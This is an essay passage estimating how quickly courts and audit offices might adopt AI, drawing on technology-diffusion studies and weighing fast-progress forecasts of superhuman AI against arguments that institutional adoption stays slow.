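If AI is a normal technology, the history of other technologies should indicate how long adoption will take. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2008) estimated the lag between a technology's invention and its adoption in a country, using data on 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. The average lag was 47 years and the median was 35. The published version (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) gives an average of 45 years.

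The researchers tracked how much each country used a technology over time. They inferred the date of adoption from the shape of the usage curve, which is steep soon after adoption and flatter later, rather than from archival records of first use. The curves imply that the United States adopted steam and motor ships in 1813 and Nigeria in 1959, which is 25 and 171 years after the first American steamboat patent in 1788. About a third of the estimates were too implausible or imprecise to use.

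Newer technologies spread much faster. Steamships and railways took about a century to reach half of the countries studied, while personal computers and the internet took less than 15 years. On average, a technology invented ten years after another took 4.3 fewer years to reach a country. *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, by Fink, Menéndez and Raffo for the World Intellectual Property Organization, extended the work to 31 technologies. It found average delays of 14 years for personal computers, 6 for the internet and 2 for 4G mobile networks. Some physical technologies were still slow, as electric vehicles took 37 years and solar power took 56.

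The simplest way to apply these estimates to chatbots is to extend the trend, but this gives an absurd result. ChatGPT came out in 2022, 49 years after the date that Fink and colleagues give for the invention of the personal computer. If the lag fell by 4.3 years per decade from 14 years, it would now be:

14 − 4.9 × 4.3 ≈ −7 years

If Comin and Hobijn's trend were extended to chatbots, the average country would have adopted them seven years before they were invented, and Comin and Hobijn accept that the trend can't continue forever. Fink and colleagues fit a curve in which the adoption lag shrinks by a percentage each year, so it never becomes negative. Extending their curve for technologies invented after 1990 to 2022 gives a lag of about 1.6 years, but that curve is based on only three technologies, all of them generations of mobile network.

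There are also deeper reasons these numbers don't transfer to a court or an audit office. They start at invention, so they include the time before anyone could buy the product. They describe whole countries, and chatbots can be common in a country whose judges have none. The 4G figure counts people who live within reach of a network, whether or not they use it, so it is closer to a measure of access than of adoption. And AI arrives through computers and internet connections that most institutions in rich countries already have, whereas railways required laying track.

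The effect of delay differs even more. In Comin and Hobijn's model, the most productive methods improve by 1.4% a year, and each extra year of delay in adoption lowers a country's income per person by about 2%, so a two-year delay would lower it by about 4%. On Mozilla's doubling time, a two-year-old model can handle tasks only about a twentieth as long as the newest can. Income and task length are very different, but the comparison shows why a delay that hardly mattered for steamships could matter a great deal for AI.

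One finding that probably does transfer is that heavy use of a technology can lag long after its adoption. Fink and colleagues found that developing countries use the technologies they have adopted only 53% as intensively as advanced economies do. Mobile networks are an exception, so the difference isn't inevitable. The closest precedent for a checking institution may be the digitisation of the English courts, which is still unfinished and has taken far longer than installing computers did.

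### If AI progress outruns the schedule

Some forecasters think AI will change too quickly for any of these schedules. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) predicted that superhuman AI would have a greater impact over the following decade than the Industrial Revolution. In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues, a group that includes several of the same forecasters, concluded that a "superhuman AI researcher" would likely arrive in 2027 unless AI companies deliberately slowed down. They use the term to mean, roughly, that a company would rather have only AI researchers than the best human researchers working without AI. They gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

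Suppose an audit office began a 24-month preparation in December 2026. It would finish in December 2028, take a month to switch to the newest model, and start routine work in January 2029. In the faster half of this forecast's outcomes, for at least the last year of that preparation, AI would already be able to do all the work of both the auditors and the ministry they audit.

The forecast could easily be wrong. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the group's model had put the probability of the speed-up in AI progress that they now infer from METR's report below 4%. Unexpectedly fast progress is a reason to expect AI sooner, but it also shows that the model wasn't reliable. The group's simpler methods gave dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028. Kapoor and colleagues dispute the basis of many such forecasts, which tend to measure AI on tasks where a computer can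 easily check the answer. In their tests of open-ended research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers that leading AI agents wrote.

Very capable AI might also shorten P. It could draft the contract, prepare the security documents and write training exercises based on the office's own files. But it could not make the fiscal year start sooner, and a legislature would still have to vote for the money. Narayanan and Kapoor expect many such limits to lie outside the AI system, so improving the system's design can't remove them. But in their guide they concede that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to their essay, argues that their predictions about how well AI would forecast events and persuade people are already false or soon will be. Those predictions are about what AI can do, so the claim about slow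 organisations could be true even if they are wrong.

Much of the disagreement is about whether AI can have large effects before slow organisations adopt it. Even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right that the average hospital or ministry adopts AI slowly, AI companies and the Pentagon, arguably the organisations that most need oversight, may adopt new models fast enough to get far ahead of the courts and auditors that check them.

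Lifland and colleagues want AI companies to pause or substantially slow the development of frontier models, ideally followed by an international agreement. Kapoor and colleagues accept that slowing change can provide valuable time, but they object to preserving existing institutions as a goal in itself and put more weight on reforming them. The two proposals work best together for an institution that needs 24 months to prepare. A 12-month pause would let it complete half of its preparation before progress resumed, if it started at once. If it waited for the next model before asking for the money, the pause would save it no time.
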